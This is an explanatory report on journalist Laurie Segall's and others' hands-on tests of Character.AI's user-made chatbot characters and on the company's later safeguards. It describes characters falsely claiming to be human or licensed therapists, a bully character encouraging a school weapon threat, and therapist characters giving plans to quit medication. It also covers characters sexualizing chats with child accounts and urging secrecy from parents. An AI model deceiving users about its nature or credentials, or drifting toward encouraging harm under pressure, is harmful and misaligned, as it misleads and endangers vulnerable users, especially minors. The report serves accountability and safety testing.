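# Laurie Segall's tests of Character.AI and what they found about its user-made characters

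## What is Character.AI, and why did Laurie Segall test it?

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk with chatbot characters, most of them written by other users, that run on the company's language model. It is a companion chatbot service, built more for conversation, role-play and emotional company than for tasks. In October 2024, the American journalist Laurie Segall described on CBS News how she and her team had tested some of these characters. She said that a "psychologist" claimed medical training, a character claimed to be human, and no crisis resources appeared when self-harm came up.

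Segall had been CNN's senior technology correspondent. She left in 2019 and co-founded the company that became Mostly Human Media, which she runs. She began looking into Character.AI because of the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to its characters, and the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, brought against the company.

Two Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. The site opened to the public in September 2022, and its phone apps came out in 2023. The technology news site Futurism reports that the company claims over 20 million monthly users and has repeatedly declined to tell journalists what share of them are minors. Segall told CBS that people between 18 and 25 were one of its biggest groups of users, and that many teenagers also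 used it.

### How users make a character

Garcia's (2024) lawsuit, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, describes the creation page in unusual detail because much of the legal argument depends on who writes a character's words. According to the complaint, the user enters a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting that opens each conversation. Another field, the definition, accepts any text, though creators most often use it for sample dialogue, with each line written as a name, a colon and a message. The user then chooses whether the character is open to everyone, only people with the link, or nobody else.

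The company's guide for creators, the *Character Book*, describes a quick mode that produces a character in under a minute. If the character has a recognizable name, such as Albert Einstein, the creator may need to add little else, because the model has already been trained on a good deal of text about him.

After the greeting, the model writes everything the character says, so the creator of a "psychologist" did not type the reply in which it claims to have medical training. The creator may have written a degree into the description, or the model may have supplied one unprompted, and the user can't tell which from the reply. The creator can see how many people have talked to the character but can never read the conversations.

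The creator's text influences a character's replies but doesn't fully control them. The *Character Book* lists four influences on a reply: the fields the creator filled in, user feedback such as star ratings, the information the user has entered about themselves, and the conversation so far. It warns that a character built to play a word game may drop the game and follow along if the user changes the subject.

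Garcia's side tested how well characters follow their instructions. In June 2024, a tester opened an account with a stated age of 13 and made three characters. The first was instructed never to kiss anyone, but within a few exchanges the model had her kissing the user. The second was instructed never to tell a story, but told one at the first request. The third was instructed never to curse, but supplied a list of curse words when asked. In a new chat, the same character balked at first, then supplied some anyway. Garcia concludes that the company alone controls what characters do, but she is the plaintiff, and her side selected these few chats. A safer conclusion is that an instruction changes how likely a reply is, but sometimes not enough to make the character comply.

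### Why a character insists that it is a psychologist, or a human

When a character "claims" something, this means only that the model's output contains those words. Tracing how the model produces one reply helps explain why it so readily generates these particular words.

According to Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, the model guesses the most likely next word from the text that came before. For a character called Psychologist, that text includes the character's name, what its creator wrote, the greeting and the chat so far. When a user asks whether the character is a real doctor, the model continues the dialogue with the line that fits best. In the novels, scripts, interviews and forum posts that language models learn from, a psychologist who is asked this question says yes and probably mentions their training, so the model also answers yes.

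The model doesn't look anything up at any step. There is no license on file, and the prediction process doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts about who or what is answering.

The yes then becomes part of the conversation the model is continuing. If the user asks where the psychologist studied, the best-fitting reply is consistent with that yes, so the model names a university. If the user voices doubt, the model continues the dialogue as a scene in which a professional defends her credentials, which looks like insistence from the outside.

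Characters come to claim they are human in the same way, but the influence of the training text is even stronger here. People wrote nearly all the conversation in that text, mostly about people, and a psychologist or a teacher is human by default. In August 2024, another of Garcia's testers asked a character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor, and it replied that it was a real person and not a bot.

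This also explains why the model ignores an instruction never to kiss but consistently stays in role as a psychologist. The creator's instruction conflicts with the patterns of romantic fiction, while the character's name and the training text both favor the psychologist role. That makes it among the easiest roles for a language model to maintain.

A company can interrupt the process by training the model to step out of the role when a user sincerely asks, adding a standing instruction to every conversation, or running a second program that checks replies before the user sees them. Garcia says Character.AI could have made its characters identify themselves as AI when asked, among other changes. She also alleges that the company programs its characters to present themselves as real people, and her written testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025) accuses AI companies of deliberately giving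 chatbots mannerisms that seem human. The allegation about programming may be true, but a character's claim to be human does not prove it, since plain role-play with no override gives the same result. Such a claim does show that any safeguard the company had against it failed on that occasion.

Some of the humanlike features were certainly design choices. While the model generated a reply, the app showed three dots in a bubble, as a phone does when a friend is typing. The company also gave characters voices, and in June 2024 it added two-way voice calls.

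Against all this stood the disclaimer, a standing notice in each chat: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Barron describes it as small type at the bottom of the screen. The app displays the notice around the conversation, for the user to read. It is not a line in the dialogue, so it gives the model no reason to write a different reply. (The company has not published exactly what text it feeds the model, but the replies people got are hard to square with a model that had been told to disown its role.)

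The disclaimer's wording was also weak. "Made up" could describe an actor's lines, so a teenager could believe the notice and still suspect that a person was typing. According to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Segall said young people were trading theories online about whether the characters were real, "when of course they're not." The disclaimer technically covers a character's claim to be human, since that is also something the character says. But a user who asks whether a character is human and is told yes has to reject that answer because of a general notice they have already seen many times.

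### Editing a character's replies

Users could also rewrite what a character had said. Garcia understands that the word "edited" then appeared beneath the message. Because the conversation so far helps shape the model's next reply, an edit probably influenced what the character said next.

The feature became a point of dispute in the Setzer case. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that the user had rewritten a number of replies to make them explicit, and that the user, not the character, had written the most graphic ones. Garcia acknowledges that some messages carry the label. But she says that she cannot see the original replies, that they may have been worse, and that the company should have the records.

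In a hands-on test, a reporter or researcher talks to the product as a user would and records its replies. Editing makes those records less reliable, because a screenshot with the label cropped out could show words that the tester wrote. A screen recording of the whole chat is much better evidence, and Garcia's side made one of a session in August 2024.

### Who could use it in 2024

Character.AI's minimum age was 13. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* gives 16 for the European Union and reports that the company did not verify ages. The only step meant to keep younger users out was asking them to type in a date of birth. A later guide from Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that users can easily enter a false one.

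Garcia's tester showed how little Character.AI's age check required. On August 15, 2024, the tester opened an account and gave August 15, 2011, as the date of birth, which made the supposed user 13 that day. Garcia notes that the industry knows this pattern as a sign of a made-up birthday. Character.AI opened the account anyway, and Mental Health Helper was among the characters the site featured for it.

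Garcia, relying partly on user reviews, puts the app's age rating in Apple's App Store at 12 and over until about July 2024 and 17 and over after that. Several one-star reviews came from children complaining that the change had locked them out. A store rating restricts access mainly through parental controls on a phone, and the website was still available. Ruoti told CBS News that the experience was at that time "the same for any age," so the adult testers in Segall's tests were using the same product as a 13-year-old.

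According to Garcia, characters presented as mental health professionals, like the psychologist, were among those the site recommended most. Garcia reproduces a page for one "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy) with a counter showing 27.4 million chats. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that users talked about a video game character who was now their therapist.

### The Setzer case and Segall's reporting

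Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He tried many characters, including therapists, and then settled on one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He kept up a romantic and sexual role-play with it for months. He quit basketball, withdrew from his family and began to get into trouble at school. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app either. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024. The next day a detective told Garcia which app had been open on his phone, and she had never heard of it.

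Garcia recovered many of the chats from Setzer's account. Barron, who reported on them a year after the lawsuit, found that the character's replies depended heavily on how Setzer worded his messages. When he wrote plainly about suicide, the Daenerys character tried to talk him out of it. When he wrote about coming home to her, the character urged him to come. A person who knew him might have heard the same meaning in both, but the model was continuing the dialogue as written, so it treated the first as a plea for help and the second as part of a love scene.

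One of the therapist characters did once suggest that he contact a suicide hotline. That suggestion was dialogue from the model, which depends on the role and the phrasing. A crisis pop-up, by contrast, is a notice with a helpline number that the app itself displays when a message appears to concern self-harm. It can work regardless of role or phrasing, provided the app detects the message.

Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in federal court in Florida on October 22, 2024. She argued that Character.AI was a defective product sold without adequate warnings, and that its design caused her son's death. She also alleged that the company had programmed it to pass itself off as a real person and as a licensed psychotherapist. Google told CBS News that it had no part in developing the product. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle.

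Segall had been following the story for months before the filing. She interviewed Garcia at length for her new show, *Dear Tomorrow*, and that October she explained the platform in a CBS report that also included Garcia's interview with *CBS Mornings*. Her remarks about the tests come from that report. On October 24 the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, released an episode of its podcast *Your Undivided Attention* in which Segall discussed the case, followed by her full interview with Garcia.

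Segall told CBS that most parents had probably never heard of Character.AI. Testing it was a way to show them what it did and to check part of the lawsuit. Although outsiders couldn't examine how the company had trained its model, anyone with an account could ask a psychologist character about its qualifications.

Segall's team was not a party to the suit, so its results add something to those of Garcia's own testers. They are hardly a blind check, though, because Segall had spent months on the story and knew the plaintiff's account well. Some of her reporting also appeared with an outlet that had already taken a side. The episode page for Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024) stated as fact that chatbots had abused and manipulated Setzer for months, though his mother had first made that allegation in court two days earlier.

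## What did Segall's team try, and how did the characters respond?

Segall said on CNN's *Isa Soares Tonight* (2024) that she wanted to know whether Setzer's death was "a really tragic outlier" or "an alarm bell." The live interview aired on October 25, three days after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and is the fullest account of the tests. CBS News has a shorter one, and Segall retold parts of the story on her podcast in May 2026, in Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That’s the Problem* (2026).

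In all three accounts, Segall describes the chats after the fact, and none gives a whole conversation. CNN also warns that its transcript is a rush copy, and it contains errors such as "Chatbox" for "chatbot". A difference of a word or two between the accounts may therefore mean nothing.

### The psychologist's training

Most of what Segall reported came from one character, a psychologist. She told CNN that the character had over 180 million chats, more than six times the number shown on the "licensed CBT therapist" page in Garcia's lawsuit.

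CBS News quotes Segall as saying that "oftentimes" this character would say it was a trained medical professional. On CNN, she said it had told her team the same thing. "Oftentimes" suggests several chats, but she gave no number. She also didn't say whether her testers asked about its training or the character brought it up unprompted. Unprompted claims would be worse, because even users who never thought to ask would be given the false credential.

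Segall gave a stronger version in 2026. She told her guest, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, that the testers had said they knew the psychologist wasn't real, and that it kept insisting it was a real licensed therapist. Neither of her 2024 descriptions of the test includes the word "licensed". The word matters because falsely claiming a license is against the law, as Harris points out in the same episode. Harris had used the phrase "licensed mental health therapist" shortly before Segall told her story, so she may have picked up the word from him, or she may have been describing a different chat with the psychologist.

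### The claim to be human

When Segall's team asked a bot if it was human, it said it was a human sitting behind a screen, according to CBS News, which doesn't identify the character. On CNN, Segall attributed this claim to the psychologist as well, right after the claim about medical training.

The two characters in the CBS report were probably the same one, and the findings about them may come from a single conversation. A character that has said it is a trained professional can easily go on to claim to be a person, so the result is weaker evidence of how a wizard or a talking cat on the same app would have answered.

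Segall added that the psychologist character still existed but had been "hidden from the search bar" since her team asked Character.AI about it. The timing suggests that the company hid it because of the team's question, but she did not say that the company had confirmed this. Hiding the character would have made it harder for anyone to find it and repeat the test.

### The statement about self-harm

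For the third test, Segall's team told the psychologist character that they wanted to end their life. Segall said the wording was similar to what Setzer had written to a chatbot months earlier. The character stayed in role and asked what the plan was, and no helpline or other crisis resource appeared. She said some of the other characters the team tried also asked about a plan, but she didn't say how many characters or chats there were.

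A human clinician would also ask about a plan, because someone who has one is at greater risk, and would use the answer to decide what to do next. The model could only write another line of dialogue in response. The question was therefore quite faithful role-play, and the danger was that nothing outside the role-play stepped in.

Segall compared this with ChatGPT. If a user types such a statement there, she said, a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) detects it, and the user sees a hotline number or a suggestion to talk to a professional. She presented this as ChatGPT's usual response and did not describe typing the same words into both products.

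A little later in the same CNN answer, Segall moved on to Setzer's own messages, in which the Daenerys character also asked about his intentions. That exchange comes from his chat transcripts and is evidence about what happened to him, not a result of her team's tests, though a viewer could easily have mistaken it for one.

Garcia's side ran its own tests, which are just as easy to confuse with Segall's. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, released on November 7, 2024, Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain described much the same result. She said that when a test user spoke repeatedly of suicide, no pop-up appeared, and in many instances the character came back to the subject and asked about a plan. She also said that therapist characters insisted they were real so convincingly that her testers sometimes wondered whether a person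 had taken over.

The agreement between the two sets of tests makes it less likely that Segall misremembered or happened to get a rare reply. But the tests were not fully independent. Segall says on her 2026 podcast that the Center for Humane Technology introduced her to Garcia, and Harris says that his team served as expert advisers in the case. People who shared a concern about therapist characters and suicide went looking for both and found them. Their results support the claim that the problem existed, but they are weak evidence of how common it was across the app.

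### The school bully

On CNN, Segall described a fourth test that is missing from the CBS report. Her team opened a chat with a school bully character to see whether it would notice a threat to harm others. Segall told it she was going to bring a weapon to school. At first it warned her that she could get in trouble. Later it called her brave and said she had guts. When she asked whether she had its support, it replied that it guessed so and was curious to see how far she would take it.

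In 2026 she told the story almost the same way, with "gun" in place of "weapon," and estimated that the change came after about four messages. She said it happened because these systems are designed to go in the direction the user wants.

This is the most informative of the four tests, because Segall reported the order of the replies and included the one that counted in the character's favor. A tester who stopped after the first message would have recorded a pass. But "do I have your support?" is a leading question, and a bully who has just praised someone's courage is likely to say yes. The test shows that a few messages of mild pressure could turn a warning into encouragement, but not how many users would apply such pressure. A teenager who was serious about the threat might well do so.

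### Sexual content and children's accounts

None of Segall's accounts describes a test of sexual content. When CNN host Isa Soares brought up sexual conversations, Segall talked about the app's empathetic design and the psychologist. In 2026 she called Setzer's chatbot "highly sexualized," but she was describing transcripts she had read. The tests in which characters turned sexual despite instructions not to came from Garcia's side.

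Segall doesn't describe testing the age check. No report of the tests includes the age her team gave when it signed up, or describes anyone posing as a child. The missing age matters less than it would in most tests, because in October 2024 users of every age got the same product. But the tests can't show how easily a 13-year-old, or a younger child, could sign up.

Segall said on CNN that one of Character.AI's largest groups of users was aged 13 to 25, while the CBS report gave the range as 18 to 25. She attributed the 13 to 25 figure to the founders, not to any testing.

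The show notes for the October 24 podcast, from the Center for Humane Technology, don't mention any tests.

### When did the self-harm test take place?

The third test is the most serious of those CBS reported, but its meaning depends on when it took place, and nobody has published that date. Segall told CBS News that the company now said it had added a self-harm resource, but "we haven't experienced that as of last week." She said on CNN on Friday, October 25, that her team had not seen the promised guardrails in its testing "over the last week." Garcia had filed her suit that Tuesday, and the CBS report followed. The tests Segall meant therefore probably took place in mid-October, perhaps continuing until shortly before the CNN interview.

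Character.AI's own statement is much vaguer about when the pop-up went live. In the statement, which CNN (2024) read on air on the morning of October 25, the company said it had introduced numerous safety measures "over the past six months," including a pop-up that directs users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The pop-up could have gone live at any point between late April and the broadcast.

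The significance of this result depends on when Character.AI switched on its crisis pop-up. If the company did so in June, the pop-up failed when Segall's team typed a plain statement of suicidal intent, which would be a grave finding about a safeguard the company was citing in its defense. If the company did so in the week of the lawsuit, the team tested the app before it had the pop-up. The result would still reflect badly on Character.AI, which would have gone without such a basic feature for about two years after opening to the public, but it wouldn't be evidence of whether the pop-up worked.

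The pop-up may also have been live for only some users. Companies often release a change to some users before others, or on phones before the website, and Segall didn't say which version her team used. The company's statement said that certain terms trigger the pop-up, but Segall gave only the gist of what her team typed. If the pop-up was live for her team, different wording might have triggered it.

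Segall was fairly careful to date her observation, and she told CBS that whether the changes would make the app safer for young people "remains to be seen." If someone repeats her finding without the date, as "Character.AI shows no crisis resources," her test can't support it as a statement about the app after the company's announcement. Checking that would require typing the same sentence to the same character when the pop-up was certainly live.

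### How much a few chats can show

The news coverage gives little of the detail needed to repeat these tests. CBS News doesn't give the number of chats, the exact prompts, the account's stated age or any character name beyond "the psychologist bot". CNN adds the number of chats, the school bully and the gist of a few messages. Other testers have published more. ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' group, defined what it counted as a harmful reply and released full transcripts of its conversations. A report in the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm involving AI, lists the stated age of the testers' account as 14 and quotes the threats of school violence they typed.

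*My AI Boyfriend* (2026), a later episode of Segall's podcast, shows why exact words matter. Segall visits a pop-up dating café in New York run by a different company, Ava, and listeners can hear parts of her conversations with its AI companions. One of them, Claire, describes itself as "not flawless, just fully human, with scars and hopes intertwined." When Segall objects that it is an AI, it replies, "Caught me." The full line sounds at least partly like a figure of speech, and Claire dropped the claim at the first challenge, but a summary could reduce the exchange to another chatbot claiming to be human. Readers can't make that kind of judgment about the psychologist from a one-line paraphrase.

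Even so, a single failure proves that the app could produce such a reply, however small the sample.

But a single failure is almost no evidence of how often failures happen. If the team had tried the self-harm statement in one chat and got no pop-up, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. Ten failures in ten chats would raise the lower end to about 69 percent. These intervals also assume that the chats are a random sample of what users say, but Segall's team chose its characters and prompts to look for problems. Segall didn't give the total number of chats, so we can't tell whether the failures she described were typical or the worst the team saw.

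If the psychologist character had claimed to be human in only one chat in a thousand, it would still have done so in 180,000 of 180 million chats.

The model's replies vary from one chat to the next, but a pop-up triggered by particular words should respond to the same sentence the same way every time. If the pop-up was live and missed the sentence that Segall's team typed, it would probably have missed that sentence for everyone who typed it. One well-documented miss would then be strong evidence of a gap, but the record would need to include the exact sentence, the date and a screen recording, since a tester could have closed a notice before taking a screenshot.

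## How did Character.AI respond, and did its changes work?

Character.AI first responded in a statement from Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, which CBS News quoted in the report that included Segall's findings. Ruoti said the company already had protections against sexual content and "suicidal/self-harm behaviors," which applied to all users but took account of "the unique sensitivities of minors." Minors and adults still used the same version, but he said stricter features for minors would launch "imminently."

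Ruoti's claim that Setzer had rewritten some replies may be true, but it doesn't rebut Segall's findings. Her team didn't report testing sexual content, and nobody has suggested that they edited any replies. Editing couldn't explain the self-harm result, because the user's messages, not the character's, trigger the crisis pop-up.

The statement did not address the psychologist character's claims to be medically trained and human. The closest it came was a promise to revise the disclaimer to remind users that AI is not a real person. The new wording was clearer, but it still appeared outside the dialogue. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described a 2025 test in which a supposed teenager pointed the notice out to a character. The character replied that the notice was "just there as a legal statement" and that the character itself was "100% real."

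False credentials were still an issue in May 2026, when Pennsylvania sued the company. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the state alleges that a character claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed there and gave a fake license number.

The company had set out its plans on October 22, 2024, the day Garcia sued, in a blog post called "Community Safety Updates." In the post, quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Character.AI lawsuit*, the company said that its policy banned the promotion or depiction of self-harm or suicide, and that it was continually training its model to comply. It also said it planned to change the model for minors. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* later dated changes meant to block sexual chats with minors to the same day, but Ruoti's statement shows that minors did not yet have a separate version.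 In a statement to Central Florida Public Media (2024), the company said it was "heartbroken" by Setzer's death and again promised new guardrails for users under 18.

### When does the crisis pop-up appear?

In its blog post, the company said it had "recently" added a pop-up that appears when a user types "certain phrases related to self-harm or suicide." The post gives no date, though "recently" makes a launch shortly before the lawsuit somewhat more likely.

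The simplest version of such a system compares each message with a list of phrases and displays the notice if it finds a match. The list covers only the phrases someone thought to include, and people in distress don't all use the same ones.

About a week after the announcement, Futurism's Harrison Dupré reported in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* that the pop-up appeared three times in 16 conversations with characters that offered help to people in distress. Only two very specific phrases triggered it. A dozen other plain statements of suicidal thoughts or intent did not, including one about acting that same day.

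One of the statements that failed to trigger the pop-up said that the user wanted to end their life, which is also the gist of what Segall's team typed. Her team would probably have seen no pop-up even if the company had switched it on. Her exact words are unknown, so this isn't a strict repeat of her test, but it shows that the gap she described was still there after the company announced its fix.

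The pop-up was also easy to ignore. One character with 1.5 million chats opened with a role-play in which the user was already suicidal. The pop-up appeared once in that conversation, but Harrison Dupré could keep chatting, and it didn't reappear even though she kept using urgent language and insisted that the danger was real. Another character, whose profile advertised crisis intervention, balked at her request for a helpline and asked why she needed other humans.

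Character.AI declined to answer Harrison Dupré's detailed questions, but after she sent them, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up, including two that had failed to do so before. Adding one word to one of the newly covered sentences still avoided it, as one would expect if the company had only added phrases to a list. Earlier, the psychologist character had disappeared from search after Segall's team asked about it. In both cases, a reporter's questions seem to have prompted a narrow fix, which the company did not publicly explain.

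Weeks later, Futurism wrote that the pop-up's behavior had "hardly changed." In a second review in late 2024, its adult testers looked at characters built around self-harm, using an account with a stated age of 14. They found dozens through simple keyword searches, and many claimed expertise in supporting people who injure themselves. When the tester said that they were self-harming and couldn't stop, one character continued the role-play and suggested a way to hide the signs from family. The testers never saw a content warning or the pop-up.

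Character.AI's terms already banned content that glorifies self-harm, and the company had announced that the pop-up covered self-harm as well as suicide. It did not reply to Futurism before publication. Jill Emanuele, a psychologist who read the chats, worried that a lonely teenager would learn from them that self-harm earns affection.

On December 12, 2024, Character.AI said it was improving its detection. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quotes its more cautious description of the pop-up, which would appear "in certain cases" when the company detected language about suicide or self-harm.

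KQED's Morgan Sung and her sister tried the app in 2025 with a character based on Jacob Black, the werewolf from *Twilight*. They were testing whether they could persuade it to ignore its limits, mostly on drugs and driving. At first the character refused to let them drive after taking drugs, but after some coaxing it said they could. It also told them to keep the conversation from their parents. The pop-up appeared only once, when Sung explicitly wrote that she wanted to kill herself.

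Harrison Dupré didn't list that exact sentence among the failures, so KQED's result can't show whether the pop-up had improved. It does show that the pop-up worked during a role-play that had nothing to do with mental health. The drug talk triggered nothing, but the company had never said the pop-up covered drugs.

The CBS program *60 Minutes* offers a better comparison. It tested the app in December 2025, and according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), a link to mental health resources appeared when the team told a character that they wanted to die. A similar statement had not triggered such a link in Harrison Dupré's review a year earlier. CBS paraphrases its message, so the wording of the two statements may differ, but the result suggests a real improvement.

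The team could close the link and keep chatting for as long as they liked, even while still expressing distress. Character.AI declined an interview but said in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users."

The problem with the helpline notice is that once a user closes it, the character carries on as though nothing had happened. Letting users close it isn't in itself a fault, since no notice can make someone call, and shutting a suicidal person out of the app could leave them more isolated. *60 Minutes* also read more than 300 pages of chats by Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in 2023, before the notice existed. She had told one character 55 times that she felt suicidal, and a single notice that she could close would have been a very small response to that.

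Character.AI has since added a "sentiment analysis mechanism", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Such software estimates the emotional tone of a text and could in principle detect distress that a list of fixed phrases would miss. No independent test has shown whether it does so on Character.AI.

### What changed for users under 18?

In December 2024, about seven weeks after Ruoti called stricter features imminent, Character.AI announced them. Two Texas families had sued the company that month. Teenagers would talk to a separate language model, which a spokesperson described as "more conservative," particularly about romance. CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* adds that the company planned its first parental controls for early 2025, along with a notice after each hour-long session. Teenagers would have less control over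 the notice than adults. The company also partly blamed users, saying that bad replies often resulted from users' attempts to provoke them.

The separate model could protect teenagers only if the app identified them as teenagers. The spokesperson told CBS that users still reported their own age, though the site had tools to stop anyone who failed the age gate from trying again. Those tools wouldn't stop a child who gave a false date of birth on the first try.

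KQED raised the same problem with the company in 2025, after researchers had found the age limits easy to get around. Character.AI replied that it had a version designed for teenagers. Sung's test doesn't show how well that version worked, because she and her sister are adults and KQED doesn't say what age was listed on their account.

On October 29, 2025, the company went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating seven companies over chatbots and children (Fortune, 2025). Until the deadline, minors could chat for two hours a day at first, then for less time over the following weeks. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, called the change "a bold step forward"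 and hoped it would set a higher standard for other companies, according to eWeek.

This time the company also promised to check ages. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a system that combines the company's own age model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise for the ban from child safety advocates, but also questions about how the age check would work.

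*60 Minutes* tested the new age gate within weeks of the deadline. The team found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version, which still offered open-ended chat. A child who entered a false date of birth could therefore probably sign up as easily as in 2024.

The test can't show whether the age model would have caught such a child later. The model estimates age from behavior, so it needs some behavior to analyze, and the testers were adults, so letting them stay would have been correct. A proper test would need an account registered as an adult's but used as a 13-year-old might use it, over days or weeks.

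Australia's regulator, eSafety, was harsher in its March 2026 report on Character.AI and three other companion chatbot services. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* quotes commissioner Julie Inman Grant as saying that none had "any meaningful age checks." The services relied mainly on users to state their own age. eSafety had sent its questions in October 2025, so some answers may describe Character.AI before the new system. eSafety counts the limit on open-ended chat among the changes the company made afterwards.

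The ban did at least remove the central feature from the accounts of minors who had given their true age, and it went well beyond the 2024 adjustments. How many minors moved to an adult account is unknown.

### Bankruptcy and the present state of the service

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Colin Adams, who had become chief executive after Anand left for Disney, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds."

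Besides facing lawsuits, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff, according to court papers described in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Mint reports roughly 12 million active users, well below the more than 20 million a month reported in Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The company said it would wind the platform down if it found no buyer to run it.

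The sale also revealed how many of the company's American accounts were registered to minors, a number it had long kept from journalists. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the number was more than 2.1 million out of 21 million, or about one in ten. The true share of children may be higher, since the count misses those who gave an adult's date of birth, but many of the accounts may be dormant.

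The figures come from a coalition of 42 attorneys general, led by California's Rob Bonta, that asked the court to block the sale of users' chat histories. The chats include minors' conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. The coalition also objected that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the company's existing privacy promises.

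On December 2, 2026, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new firm backed by the investment fund Octave, had won the auction for the app and the business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives the bid's total value as $32 million, including the non-cash portion. Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology.

As of that announcement, the service was still running and neither deal was final. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to close both deals around December 31. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will continue the service and maintain its safety standards, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. Children who signed up as adults will presumably have their accounts transferred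 too, unless the age model has identified them as minors.

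## How do her findings compare with those of other outlets and groups?

Journalists and campaign groups who tested Character.AI after October 2024 found the same kinds of failure Segall had described, and most published more detail. They also tried things she didn't report trying, such as sexual role-play on children's accounts. But most of the larger tests came from groups that campaign for limits on chatbots, and their testers often raised dangerous subjects themselves.

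### False credentials

The closest match to Segall's psychologist test came 15 months later. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) examined five therapy characters for two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. The five were the four most used general therapist characters and the most popular psychiatrist, and each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their medication, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

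Hengesbach and Winters chatted once with each of five characters, and one falsely claimed to be licensed. That is too few chats to estimate a failure rate, but they also published the characters' profile texts, which help show where such claims come from. One profile described its character as "a licensed therapist," so its creator had supplied the false credential. Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, and the company could have found this one by searching its site for "licensed."

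By then, therapist characters came with a notice that they were not real people or licensed professionals, but it disappeared once the user started typing. A second notice under the text box told users to treat everything as fiction. All five characters still promised that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms give it broad rights to use what people type.

The test also found that the characters became less cautious as the chat went on, which a short chat would have missed. When the user first talked of stopping their antidepressant, the characters urged caution. About 50 messages later, one therapist character was giving out a plan for coming off the drug, and it later suggested that the user "forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character also gave a plan, but took longer to do so.

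The researcher did push the therapist character by repeatedly returning to the wish to stop, and at one point thanked it and announced the decision. But a real patient who had made up their mind might do the same, and readers can judge the pressure from the published prompts. Segall's school bully character had moved in the same direction after about four messages.

Pennsylvania alleges that a psychiatrist character gave a fake license number. The allegation is unproven, but it is easier to check than most because the state can look up the number in its own records. Segall's 2024 wording, "trained medical professional," contains much less that an investigator could check.

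### Sexual content and manipulation

The most detailed test of sexual content is ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025 with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each, giving the 12-year-old's age as 13, the minimum. For each child, they picked ten characters with at least 5,000 previous interactions each, and they told every character the child's age within the first five minutes.

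The researchers spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, dropped the ones that gave only perfunctory replies, and held longer chats with the remaining 26. Over about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies: 296 of grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 of emotional manipulation, 98 of violence or harm to self or others, 58 involving mental health risks, and 44 of racism and hate speech.

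ParentsTogether Action sums this up as one harmful reply every five minutes. That rate mostly reflects the livelier characters, since the first round took only about 12.5 of the 50 hours. The definition of harm is also very broad, covering simulated sex between an adult character and a child as well as excessive praise, cuddling and a character asking for more time together. Because each reply counted separately, one bad scene could add dozens to the total.

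ParentsTogether Action acknowledges that its testers raised sensitive topics in some chats, while the characters did so in others. The published examples include both. In one, the tester playing the 12-year-old girl moved the scene toward sex with an adult character. In another, a 34-year-old teacher character took the same girl to his office, swore her to secrecy and brought up his romantic feelings himself.

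Steering makes the tests a much weaker guide to how often a child would meet such replies by accident. It matters much less for judging whether the app protected children, because the app should have stopped an adult-themed scene once the user gave her age, whoever started it. The app's filter blocked some of the most explicit replies, but the scene remained in the conversation, and one character responded to the block by pressing the child to move to a "private chat."

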